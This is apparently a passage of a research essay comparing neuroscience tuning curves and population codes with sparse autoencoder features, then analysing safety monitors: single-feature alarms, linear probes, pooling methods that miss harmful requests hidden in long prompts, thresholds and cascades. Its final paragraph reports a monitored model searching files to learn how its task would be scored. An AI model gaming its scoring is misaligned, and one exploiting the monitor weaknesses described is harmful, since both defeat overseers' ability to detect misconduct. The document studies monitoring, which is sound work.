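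Smooth tuning is another doubtful assumption. The cutoffs in JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders can make a feature jump from zero to a substantial value after a very small change in the input, and the slope is undefined at the jump. Below the cutoff the tuning curve is flat, so the activation is zero whether the feature's concept is faintly present or absent. With TopK, the position of the jump also depends on the other features.

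Most tuning curves also describe a single property, such as an angle, that the experimenter can vary while keeping the rest fixed. Texts differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows in advance which property a feature responds to. A polysemantic unit's weak activations might lie on the slope of one concept's curve or at the peak of another's. Kriegeskorte and Wei caution that even in the brain a tuning curve is a descriptive tool, and that treating it as the mechanism can distract from other influences on a neuron's activity.

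Fisher information can avoid the problem of imaginary noise if we apply it to a language model's output, which is already a probability distribution over the next token. For a small change Δ**h** in the internal state, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\mathbf{h}^{\mathsf T}G\,\Delta\mathbf{h}$$

where *G* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests this formula on 303 removals of single features from a TopK autoencoder in the language model Pythia-410M. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for activation size alone. So activation size is a good guide to how much removing a feature changes the predictions,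 but the sensitivity of the model in that direction also matters.

The formula partly supports ignoring weak activations, because halving a small activation cuts the divergence to a quarter. If *G* were the same for every text, the strongest tenth of the exponential unit's activations would account for 60 percent of the total divergence, compared with 33 percent if the effect were proportional to activation. But this total adds up the effects of removing activations one at a time. If ten weak activations change the internal state by the same amount in the same direction, removing them all together produces a hundred times the divergence of removing one, as long as the combined change is small enough for the formula to hold.

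## Recordings of preferred stimuli and population codes in the brain

Calculations of how much a neuron's activity reveals about a stimulus start from a measured tuning curve. During a recording, the experimenter has a few hours to find out what the neuron responds to, and can try only a tiny sample of possible stimuli. Some neuroscientists have used that time to look for the stimulus that makes each neuron fire most. Others have recorded many neurons' responses to a fixed set of stimuli and studied what their joint activity reveals.

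### The search for the best stimulus

Later studies of preferred stimuli followed the approach David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used around 1960. They lowered an electrode into the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat until it picked up a single cell, then moved spots and bars of light around a screen until the cell fired vigorously. Lighting the whole screen did very little, but a bar in the right place and at the right angle could produce a burst of spikes. The method resembles labelling a unit from its top examples, except that Hubel and Wiesel could turn the bar and hear at once whether the firing changed. They also studied the low end of the range by mapping places where light reduced a cell's firing.

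In 1972, Horace Barlow used findings like these to build a general theory, often called the single-neuron doctrine. It holds that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a very large number, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Barlow also proposed that faster firing means greater certainty that the neuron's feature is present. If so, a label based on the strongest responses would also apply to weaker ones, as long as the reader took a weak response to mean that the feature is possibly present. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues suggested that the Arabic feature might track the model's confidence.

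The best-known evidence for such selective neurons comes from a 2005 study in which Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes deep in the temporal lobe to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. Of 993 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrode couldn't separate), 132 responded to at least one picture. The team then showed the patients new views of the people and things that had drawn responses. One unit responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other faces. Another responded to photographs and drawings of Halle Berry, and to her written name.

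Researchers now call these neurons concept cells. Cao (2025) describes similar "identity neurons" in the human amygdala and hippocampus, which respond to many different images of one person.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted a response only if it exceeded the unit's average baseline by at least five standard deviations and contained at least two spikes. With more than 90,000 combinations of unit and picture to test, a more lenient rule would have produced many false alarms. But under the strict rule, a unit could respond weakly and consistently to other people and still appear to respond to only one.

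The team gave three reasons for not calling these neurons grandmother cells, a term for neurons that each stand for a single person or thing. Some units responded to more than one person. The sessions were also too short to test more than a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. Finally, if a few dozen pictures were enough to find one that triggered a response, each unit probably responds to many things.

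Rough arithmetic supports the last reason. If a patient can recognise 20,000 things and each unit responds to exactly one of them, 94 pictures should activate about 5 of the 993 units. To get 132 responsive units, each of the 993 would have to respond to about 30 things. The true number of things per unit could be lower, because researchers tend to choose pictures that patients know well, and units may be more likely to respond to those. Still, "Jennifer Aniston" is probably an incomplete label even for the strong responses. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, go further and call the one-cell-one-face theory a straw man, because researchers had long proposed population codes for recognising individual faces.

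### Adding up many neurons

Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues provided the classic example of a population code in 1982. They trained monkeys to move a handle from a central point in one of eight directions, and recorded from the motor cortex. Of the 323 cells that were active in the task, 241 fired at rates that varied smoothly with direction. For about three quarters of those, a cosine fitted well:

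$$D(\theta)=b+c\,\cos(\theta-\theta_0)$$

where *D* is the firing rate, *b* the baseline, *c* the size of the change and θ₀ the preferred direction. The curve is so broad that the cell still fires above baseline for movements 80 degrees from the one it prefers. No single cell could therefore specify the direction precisely.

The whole population could. Georgopoulos and colleagues represented each cell by an arrow **u**ᵢ in its preferred direction, multiplied it by how far the cell's firing was above or below baseline, and added up the arrows:

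$$\mathbf{P}=\sum_i (D_i-b_i)\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

The sum, called the population vector, pointed close to the direction the monkey moved. In 1986, they showed that the method also worked for movements in three dimensions.

In this calculation, a cell that fires below its baseline counts as evidence for the direction opposite to its preferred one. If the preferred directions are evenly spread around the circle and all the cells have the same cosine tuning, the cells below baseline contribute half of the population vector's length, while the most active sixth of the cells contribute about 30 percent. Leaving out the cells below baseline would still give the right direction on average. But if the cells are equally noisy and their noise is independent, the typical error would grow by about 41 percent, the same as if we had recorded half as many cells.

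Haxby and colleagues made a similar argument about whole brain regions in 2001. They scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures, then split each person's data in half. In 96 percent of comparisons, the pattern of activity for a category in one half was more similar to the pattern for the same category in the other half than to the pattern for a different one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy hardly fell when they removed the regions that responded most to the category in question. They could also distinguish the other categories using only regions that responded most to a single category.

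The experiment is good evidence that weaker responses carry information about categories, but a scanner doesn't measure single neurons. Each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of cells or more, so a weak response could come from a few neurons firing strongly among many silent ones.

Nancy Kanwisher and others objected more generally that the brain doesn't necessarily use the information an analyst can decode from a region. Experimenters calculate the population vector, for example, and the brain may not use it. Panzeri and colleagues similarly note that estimates of how many neurons are enough for a given level of accuracy assume that later stages of processing don't discard any of the information. Stimulating the brain tests more directly what it uses. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, cite evidence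 that stimulating face patches, which are clusters of face-selective cells, distorts the appearance of faces but not of other objects. If the brain relied heavily on these regions' weaker responses to other objects, stimulation should distort the appearance of those objects too.

### Keeping the neurons that others discard

A weak response is different from weak tuning, because even a sharply tuned neuron responds weakly when its preferred stimulus is absent. A weakly tuned neuron responds at similar rates to nearly every stimulus. In the human hippocampus, strongly tuned neurons make up less than 20 percent of those recorded, and researchers often leave the rest out of their analyses.

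In *Theta-phase dependent neuronal coding during sequence learning in human single neurons*, Reddy, Self and colleagues (2021) recorded 551 neurons while nine patients learned a fixed sequence of five to seven pictures. They called the picture that evoked the most spikes the neuron's preferred one, and kept the 452 neurons whose preference was consistent across different parts of the data. Only 102 of these passed the usual statistical test for strong tuning.

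The team then measured when each neuron fired relative to the theta rhythm, a regular rise and fall in voltage that repeats four to eight times a second. On average, neurons fired at 233 degrees of the cycle for the picture before the preferred one, 181 degrees for the preferred picture and 117 degrees for the one after it. The pictures before and after evoked the same average firing rate, so only the timing distinguished them. The main results held for both strongly and weakly tuned cells.

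This is good evidence against excluding weakly tuned neurons, because researchers would normally have left out most of the cells in the study. But the differences are averages over hundreds of cells, and the team had already removed 99 neurons with inconsistent preferences. The finding also concerns the timing of spikes, which has no obvious counterpart in the single number that a feature produces for each token.

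Lee, James and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices*, studied firing strength instead. They showed mice 500 dots moving in a wide range of directions, with no dot moving in exactly the average direction. In sessions with a 90-degree range, 430 of the 1,312 neurons they recorded in the primary visual cortex, about a third, were selective for the overall direction of motion. The population's activity encoded the average direction reliably even though most neurons were not significantly tuned. The untuned neurons may have contributed little, since the tuned third might supply most of the information about direction. Decoding the direction from the other two thirds alone would better test their contribution.

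Panzeri and colleagues' review suggests that many neurons add little information. A small, well-chosen subset can carry nearly all the information in the recorded population. Studies that average over random groups of neurons usually find that information keeps rising as the groups get larger, but larger groups are also more likely to include the few very informative neurons. Those neurons may still be informative at moderate firing rates, so the small-subset result is better evidence for ignoring some neurons than for ignoring weak responses.

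### Face cells and objects that are not faces

The top examples of a face cell are, by definition, mostly faces, and researchers have studied these cells almost entirely with faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, recorded from cells in and around the face patches of macaque monkeys while showing them hundreds of objects. The cells gave graded responses to the objects, and the pattern of these responses predicted how strongly a cell favoured faces. Colour and simple shape didn't explain this relationship. The responses to objects also gave information about a cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not. Responses far below a neuron's strongest can therefore help explain what it responds to.

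One possible explanation is that the cells measure how much something looks like a face. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) tested this with photographs of objects in which people sometimes see faces. It compared the ten that people rated least face-like with the ten ordinary objects rated most face-like. Both sets were rated about 3 out of 10, so cells that only tracked the ratings should have responded to them equally. Instead, the cells responded about 0.15 standard deviations more to the pictures with illusory faces. The effect is small and the paper calls it difficult to interpret, but it suggests that "face-likeness" isn't quite the right label for the weaker responses either.

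*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) describes an experiment in which non-face objects activated face cells only when they appeared above a body, where a face would normally be. Adding a body did not change the response to an actual face, so the strongest responses alone would not have shown that bodies mattered.

The usual mathematical description of a face cell resembles the calculation for an artificial neuron. As *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) explains, the cell's response is

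$$r=\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c_0$$

where **f** lists the features of the face, **c** is the cell's preferred axis and *c*₀ is a constant. If this formula holds for every image, a weak response specifies a position along the axis just as well as a strong one does, and researchers could find the axis from either faces or objects.

Shi, Bi and colleagues tested this by showing monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects and fitting one axis to each set. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, a cell's two axes tended to match. Then the axis for faces changed, while the one for objects stayed the same. In one face patch, 62 percent of cells reversed their tuning for faces in the two dimensions that accounted for most of the variation between images. The later responses were better for telling faces apart, given enough cells.

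The two studies are compatible if a cell's weaker responses to objects show how it detects faces but not how it later distinguishes between them. A description based on objects alone would be wrong about the later response to faces, and one based on faces alone would miss the earlier, more general rule. Shi, Bi and colleagues also tested units in the image classifier AlexNet and found that each unit's axes for faces and objects did agree. They had to agree, because the features in **f** came from the same layer of AlexNet as the units.

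### Images that make a neuron fire least

Vinken and colleagues looked at responses below the top of the range. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) looked for images that reduce a neuron's firing as much as possible. They studied macaque neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, and V4, an area that responds to more complex shapes, textures and colours. Because they could not show a monkey a million images, they built a digital twin of each neuron, a model that predicts its response to any image.

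1. Record from the neurons while the monkey looks at 7,500 to 15,000 different images in a session.
2. Train a model to predict each neuron's response, using features from an image classifier.
3. Test the predictions on new images and keep the neurons for which they correlate at above 0.4 with the average recorded response. This left 443 of 453 neurons in V1 and 205 of 394 in V4.
4. Run 1.2 million photographs through the model and rank them from least to most exciting.
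5. Separately, start from random noise and change the image in 256 steps to raise or lower the predicted response.

They gave all the images the same overall contrast, so that a dull or faint picture wouldn't win simply by being faint.

The images that excited a neuron least tended to resemble one another, whereas they should be a random assortment if the neuron only detected its preferred feature. In V1, the least exciting images often shared a particular orientation, texture or fineness of pattern. In V4, they shared more complex properties such as contour arrangements and colour combinations. Karantzas and colleagues measured the resemblance with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of similarity. For most neurons, the ten least exciting images were more similar to each other than to random images, by about as much as the ten most exciting ones were.

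In the real neurons, the least exciting images differed from the most exciting ones in several properties at once. Textbook V1 cells, simulated for comparison, did not show this pattern. The least exciting images for a simulated simple cell had the preferred orientation, but with the light and dark stripes shifted, while those for a simulated complex cell had nothing in common.

In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) found no consistent relationship between the images that excite a neuron most and those that excite it least, using models of 219 V4 neurons. If two neurons had similar preferred images, their least exciting images were hardly more alike than chance would predict. Even a perfect description of a V4 neuron's top images would therefore be of almost no help in predicting what suppresses it.

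### Checking the digital twins

The results depend on whether the twins predict the weakest responses correctly, because a model can be accurate on ordinary images and wrong about extreme ones. For each neuron, Karantzas and colleagues checked the recorded response to the test image with the lowest predicted response. Most neurons with graded responses had fired below their baseline rate. They also tested the extreme images on a second set of models, trained separately and, for V4, with a different architecture. These models also ranked the images near the top and bottom of the range.

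The strongest confirmation comes from Gondur and colleagues, who used their own models to choose images and then showed them to a monkey in a later recording session. The typical V4 neuron's response to the images predicted to excite it least fell at about the 5th percentile of its responses to random photographs, and its response to the images predicted to excite it most fell at about the 98th. The least exciting images also produced less firing than a blank grey screen, so they suppressed the neuron.

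Karantzas and colleagues analyzed the low end of the response range only in what they call non-sparse neurons, which have graded responses to most images. To qualify, a neuron needed a skewness (a measure of how lopsided a distribution is) below 2, and 315 of the 443 neurons in V1 and 168 of the 205 in V4 did. The other neurons had baselines close to zero and responded strongly to only a few images. A neuron that is almost silent can't fire much less, so its weakest responses have no clear ranking. When the model predicted the least exciting test image for one of these neurons, the recorded response to that image could be almost anywhere in the neuron's range.

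In the earlier version of their study, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) called the cutoff of 2 inherently arbitrary. In the later version, they justify it as roughly the skewness of an exponential distribution and note that neurons vary continuously, with no natural gap. They also first took the matched contrast to ensure that differences in response came from the features, but later accept that contrast may still have some effect, especially for suppression.

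Finally, the team tested whether responses between the extremes vary smoothly. They scored about 200,000 images by their similarity to a neuron's most and least exciting images, and used the two scores to predict its response. In V4, this explained 23 percent of the variance for non-sparse neurons, compared with 4 percent when they used random images as the reference points. For sparse neurons, it explained 13 percent, and the least exciting images added almost nothing. So for non-sparse neurons, similarity to both extremes helps predict the responses in between, but leaves most of the variance unexplained. These figures describe the responses of digital twins, which only approximate those of real neurons.

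### How far the comparison carries

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers can only find a unit's strongest response among the inputs they try. For one V4 model neuron, Gondur and colleagues found that each equal increase in the strongest response required multiplying the number of images. The top and bottom examples resembled those from 30 million images only once the sample reached a million. A language model's top examples also depend on the size and type of the corpus, as they did for the BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied.

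However, researchers can test far more inputs on an artificial network than on a brain. Karantzas and colleagues collected at most about 20,000 responses per neuron, while Paulo and colleagues recorded activations on 10 million tokens. Researchers can also read the activations exactly, repeat any input and change one word at a time. Gondur and colleagues found real V4 responses too noisy for people to predict accurately, so they asked volunteers to predict the models' responses. Interpretability researchers can check a claim about weak activations on the network itself, without a digital twin.

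The shape of the response distributions is a more serious difference. Gondur and colleagues compared neurons with units in ResNet-50, measured after the ReLU. The last row below gives calculated values for a hypothetical feature that is active on one token in a thousand, with exponentially distributed activations.

| Units | Median skewness |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 1.17 |
| Macaque V4 | 0.87 |
| Macaque inferotemporal cortex | 0.69 |
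| ResNet-50, early layer | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50, middle layer | 2.06 |
| ResNet-50, late layer | 4.43 |
| Invented sparse feature | about 67 |

The dual-feature study would have excluded the invented feature and most of the late ResNet-50 units from its analysis of the least exciting images. A sparse autoencoder feature can't go below zero, and nearly all inputs tie for its lowest activation. Its weak activations are more like a neuron's modest increases above baseline than like suppression, so the finding that the least exciting images share a theme is of little use for understanding weak activations.

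Training may be part of the reason, and not only through an autoencoder's sparsity penalty, because skewness also rose through the layers of ResNet-50 without an autoencoder. The brain also has a reason to prefer sparse activity, since spikes use a lot of energy, but Gondur and colleagues estimate that V4 benefits considerably from using both ends of the range. In an object recognition test, it took about 2.5 times as many model neurons to reach the same accuracy when each kept only its responses above a threshold. It took 1.6 times as many ResNet-50 units, measured before the ReLU, which suggests that their low ends were less useful than those of the V4 neurons.

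People's predictions show a similar difference. In a two-image test like Zimmermann and colleagues', volunteers predicted V4 model neurons best after seeing both the most and least exciting images. They did about the same after seeing only the most exciting images as after seeing none. For ResNet-50 units, they did as well with the most exciting images alone as with both kinds. This supports relying on top examples for artificial units, although it covers only ten units.

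When Gondur and colleagues trained a small network to predict the responses of ResNet-50 units, however, adding the least activating images to the training data improved its predictions substantially, even for units whose output cannot fall below zero. They suggest that a predictor trained only on the images that most activate a dog detector might learn which breeds produce slightly stronger responses without learning that cats and aeroplanes produce none. The least activating images can therefore help define the boundary of what a unit responds to, even if they share no theme that a person would recognise.

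The comparison with V4 works better for artificial neurons that can take negative values. The Llama neurons that Haider and colleagues studied had roughly bell-shaped activation distributions, so their lowest activations could be as meaningful as their highest. Karantzas and colleagues also mention image networks in which opposite ends of one direction represent opposing concepts. An autoencoder with a ReLU would need two features, one for each end of such a direction, and the top examples of either feature would show only that feature's end.

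## Monitors that must act on weak activations

A monitor reads a model's internal state while the model is in use and must either raise an alarm or not, so it can't set aside unexplained weak activations as a researcher can. The simplest kind tracks one feature with a suitable label, such as "deception", and raises an alarm when the feature's activation reaches a threshold. If the label comes from the top examples, the developer knows what activations far above the threshold mean, but usually knows little about those near it.

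### One threshold, two kinds of error

The invented unit responds strongly to A and weakly to B. For simplicity, each of the 1,000 A tokens has an activation of exactly 10, and each of the 50,000 B tokens has an activation of exactly 3. A further 100 tokens carry A faintly and also have an activation of 3. Someone reads the top examples, labels the unit "A" and sets an alarm on it.

| Threshold | A tokens caught | False alarms | Specificity | Sensitivity |
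|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 of 1,100 | 0 | 100% | 91% |
| 2 | 1,100 of 1,100 | 50,000 | 2.2% | 100% |

No threshold catches the faint A tokens without also catching the B tokens, because their activations are the same. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 2 adds 500 false alarms for each extra case it catches. That could be worthwhile if a missed case is a disaster and a false alarm only triggers a quick automatic check, but not if every alarm interrupts a user. At the lower threshold, 5 percent of all tokens set off the alarm, and if the B tokens were scattered at random, 99 percent of 100-token messages would contain at least one.

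Even the threshold of 5 looks good only because of the simplification. With the original standard deviation of 1, about 1,140 B tokens have activations above 5, so more than half the alarms would be false. The cutoff of 7 mentioned earlier would avoid nearly all of these false alarms.

### The "code error" alarm

The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that shutting down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature activates too much would cause too many false positives, because the feature also activates on many things that aren't code errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false positives but let some real errors through.

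The critic contrasts this with steering, in which someone finds a feature for human flourishing and sets it to ten times its maximum. Such steering uses only the extreme end of the range, so a label based on top examples might be good enough. The alarm, however, has to work on whatever activations the model produces.

A high threshold can still suit some alarms, especially those with many chances to catch the same problem. Suppose a model writes 20 faulty functions in one session, and each has a 30 percent chance of activating the feature above the threshold. If the chances are independent, the alarm misses all 20 less than 0.1 percent of the time. But if the faults are all of one subtle kind that activates the feature only weakly, the chances aren't independent and the alarm may miss every one. A high threshold is also a poor choice when a single weakly activating case can do serious harm.

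### Adding up weak hints

Instead of relying on a labelled feature, developers can train a probe, a classifier that learns from examples marked as containing the concept or not. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of every number in the internal state **h** and raises an alarm if

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b\geq t$$

Like a probe's output, a feature's activation begins as a weighted sum of the whole state, so each monitor reads a single direction. Training chooses an autoencoder's directions to help reconstruct the state, regardless of what anyone later wants to detect, whereas it chooses a probe's direction to separate labelled examples. The probe can therefore combine many faint signals, none of which would justify an alarm alone.

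Bayes' rule shows how much such signals can add up to. If the hints *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are independent once we know whether the concept *C* is present, then

$$\log\frac{P(C\mid e_1,\ldots,e_n)}{P(\text{not }C\mid e_1,\ldots,e_n)}=\log\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(e_i\mid C)}{P(e_i\mid \text{not }C)}$$

Suppose the odds that the concept is present start at 1 in 10,000, and each hint is twice as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent. One hint raises the odds only to 1 in 5,000. Ten hints multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising them to about 1 in 10.

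Correlated hints provide less evidence than independent ones. If the ten hints are five pairs of duplicates, they multiply the odds by 32, to about 1 in 300. If they are ten copies of one hint, they only double the odds, to 1 in 5,000. A probe that learns all its weights together can account for these correlations, as long as the ones in its training examples also hold in use.

The ten hints also usually won't all appear together. If each occurs in 40 percent of texts with the concept and 20 percent of other texts, a typical text with the concept contains four of them. The six missing hints are evidence against the concept, so together the ten multiply the odds by less than 3. With a hundred such hints, a typical text with the concept contains forty, and the odds rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 3.5 to 1. Weak evidence is most useful to a monitor that can combine a lot of it, much as the population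 vector in the motor cortex combines signals from hundreds of broadly tuned cells.

### Feature alarms and probes compared

Researchers usually compare monitors by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes monitors easy to compare but can hide how many alarms are false at any given threshold. The invented unit has an AUC of 0.998 as a detector of A, yet nearly 98 percent of its alarms at a threshold of 2 are false.

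An early comparison at Anthropic, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), was fairly favourable to features. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology, using either each autoencoder feature's maximum activation over the prompt or the model's raw internal state. On synthetic prompts like those used in training, the features did about as well as the raw state or slightly better. On prompts translated into other languages or rewritten in codes such as base64, the features reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw state. But on prompts written by people, the raw state at the last token did better.

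These classifiers combined many features, so they aren't evidence that an alarm based on a single feature's label would work. The team also trained small decision trees, which apply a few yes-or-no tests to individual features. The learned thresholds were all close to zero, so the trees effectively tested whether each feature was active at all and treated weak activations the same as strong ones. The trees were easier to understand than the weighted sums, but less accurate.

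Bricken, Marcus and colleagues also found that a classifier given only the residual, the part of the internal state that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, performed about as well as one given the features. This suggests that a feature monitor might leave out a lot. They suspect that shrinkage from the sparsity penalty leaves a small remnant of every feature in the residual, but they didn't test this explanation.

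In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a less favourable result when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from unfamiliar datasets, some altered to be misleading. For instance, a request to list synonyms for the words in a harmful prompt is harmless, but a monitor that only recognised harmful subject matter would flag it.

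A linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single features did much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that combined about 20 features fitted the familiar data almost perfectly but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected these probes to do better than the linear probe, because a few meaningful features seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

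Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the internal state. Their AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original state by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar text. That information might include faint signals that the autoencoder had set to zero, but the experiment doesn't show what was lost. Smith and colleagues consider several other explanations, including that harmful intent may be too loosely defined to match any small set of features. They also cite an Apollo Research study in which linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

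*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering 113 datasets on subjects from grammar to athletes' sports. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, probes built on autoencoder features outperformed the best ordinary method on 2.2 percent of datasets. On a random 60 of the datasets, this rose to 19.6 percent when the autoencoder probes used each feature's maximum over the whole text and the ordinary probes still read a single token. It fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

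Probes worked better with autoencoders that had more features and allowed more of them to be active on each token. We would expect this if weaker activity carries useful evidence, though the autoencoders also differed in other ways. Peng and colleagues explain the poor results more generally by pointing out that a reconstruction holds less information than the state it is meant to rebuild. They argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, whereas people usually specify a monitor's concept in advance.

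In the 113-dataset study, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't activate on the French phrase at all. A reader couldn't predict this failure from the feature's label, "Mentions of living rooms".

Like the label scores described earlier, scores for detecting concepts barely distinguish fully trained autoencoders from partly random ones. On a standard benchmark that uses a few features at a time, Korznikov and colleagues got averages of 0.72 for the fully trained autoencoders and 0.69 for the partly random ones.

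So when developers have labelled examples, the evidence favours probes over single-feature alarms. Weak activations may not explain the probes' better results, because the probes were also trained on the exact concept they were tested on, which is never true of a single labelled feature. Before anyone has collected labelled examples, developers can't train a probe, but they can use a feature as a rough detector.

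### From tokens to a whole conversation

A monitor produces a score for each token, but the decision is usually about a whole prompt or conversation. Combining the scores into one is called pooling. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three common methods. The first uses only the last token, and the second averages the scores of all tokens. The third, attention pooling, learns which tokens to emphasise. It computes a relevance score *u*ⱼ for each token and combines the tokens' values *v*ⱼ as

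$$\frac{\sum_j e^{u_j}v_j}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

A fourth method takes the maximum over all tokens, as an alarm on a single feature usually does.

The choice determines which weak signals the monitor can detect. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, and the scores of ordinary tokens vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that we set each threshold to give false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The share of harmful conversations caught then depends on how the signal is spread:

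| Signal | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One token raised by 8 | 2% | over 99% |
| Ten neighbouring tokens raised by 2 | 5% | 12% |
| Every token raised by 0.5 | over 99% | 8% |

The maximum almost always catches the single strong token but nearly always misses the faint signal on every token, and the mean does the opposite. Neither does well on a short run of moderate scores, but averaging every ten neighbouring tokens and taking the maximum of those averages would catch at least 98 percent of such runs. The mean does well on the faint signal partly because tokens are assumed to vary independently. In real text, the topic can raise or lower all the scores together, and averaging over a long conversation doesn't remove that shift.

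Longer texts make the differences larger. If a harmful request raises the scores of its 100 tokens by 3 each, the mean rises by 0.3 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but by only 0.0003 in one of 900,000. The maximum, by contrast, is more likely to be high by chance in a longer text, which has more tokens that could score high. The threshold of about 4.3 that gave false alarms on 1 percent of the short conversations would give them on practically every ordinary prompt of 900,000 tokens. Raising the threshold to 5.6 would bring the false alarm rate back to 1 percent, but it would also reduce the chance of catching a single token whose score is raised by 5 from 77 to 28 percent.

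Attention pooling can also dilute a signal. A token whose relevance score is 7 higher than every other token's gets 52 percent of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but 0.1 percent among 900,000.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured these effects while developing monitors for Google's Gemini models. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mainly of code. The harmful long prompts contained a harmful request somewhere among the code.

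| Pooling | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | False alarms on ordinary short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 1.1% |
| Maximum of short-window averages | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

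A head is one learned way of scoring the tokens, and these maximum probes add up the highest score from each head. The probe in the fifth row computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Kramár and colleagues adapted this idea from McKenzie and colleagues' 2025 work on detecting high-stakes conversations. The probe did almost as well as training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

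In these results, short windows did better at detecting a harmful request buried in unrelated text. The results don't cover harmful intent that shows only faintly across a whole conversation, where the mean might do better. The mean probe in the table was also linear, while the others had additional layers, so pooling isn't the only difference between the rows.

Attention pooling could learn to suit either case, but only with enough examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared it with mean pooling for probes on six language models and found it consistently worse on both datasets. The paper suggests that when evidence for the less common class is rare, training does little to make the probe attend to the relevant tokens. Weighting both classes equally helped substantially but didn't remove the gap on long responses.

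### How developers have set thresholds

Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on a separate set of short prompts. The false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the miss rate on harmful ones. But the weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts are far more common, so if one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

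Applying the same rule to the invented unit gives a threshold of 5. Weighting false alarms and misses equally would give 2, because a false-alarm rate of 5 percent is lower than a miss rate of 9 percent. Whether the faint A tokens are worth catching therefore depends on how much weight each kind of error is given, which can't be settled by improving the label.

Developers can also pass prompts with middling probe scores to a second monitor. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and a language model reads the rest. When the language model read about 8 percent of prompts, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

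A cascade suits a feature whose label fits only its strong activations. In the invented unit, activations above 5 could trigger the alarm immediately, and those between 2 and 5 could go to a second monitor. If this second monitor recognised 90 of the 100 faint A tokens and wrongly accepted 1 percent of the B tokens, sensitivity would be 99 percent and specificity 69 percent. The second monitor would have to check 5 percent of all tokens.

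Anthropic used a similar method to check the training of Claude Mythos Preview, as described in the model's April 2026 system card. It chose autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) by comparing matched texts with and without each concept, which is a better basis than a label alone. It then recorded each feature's maximum activation on a sample of training transcripts and flagged maximums that reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

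A language model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed transcripts where the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as when the monitored model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning of the rest. In one case, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the monitored model searched the file system to find out how its task would be scored.

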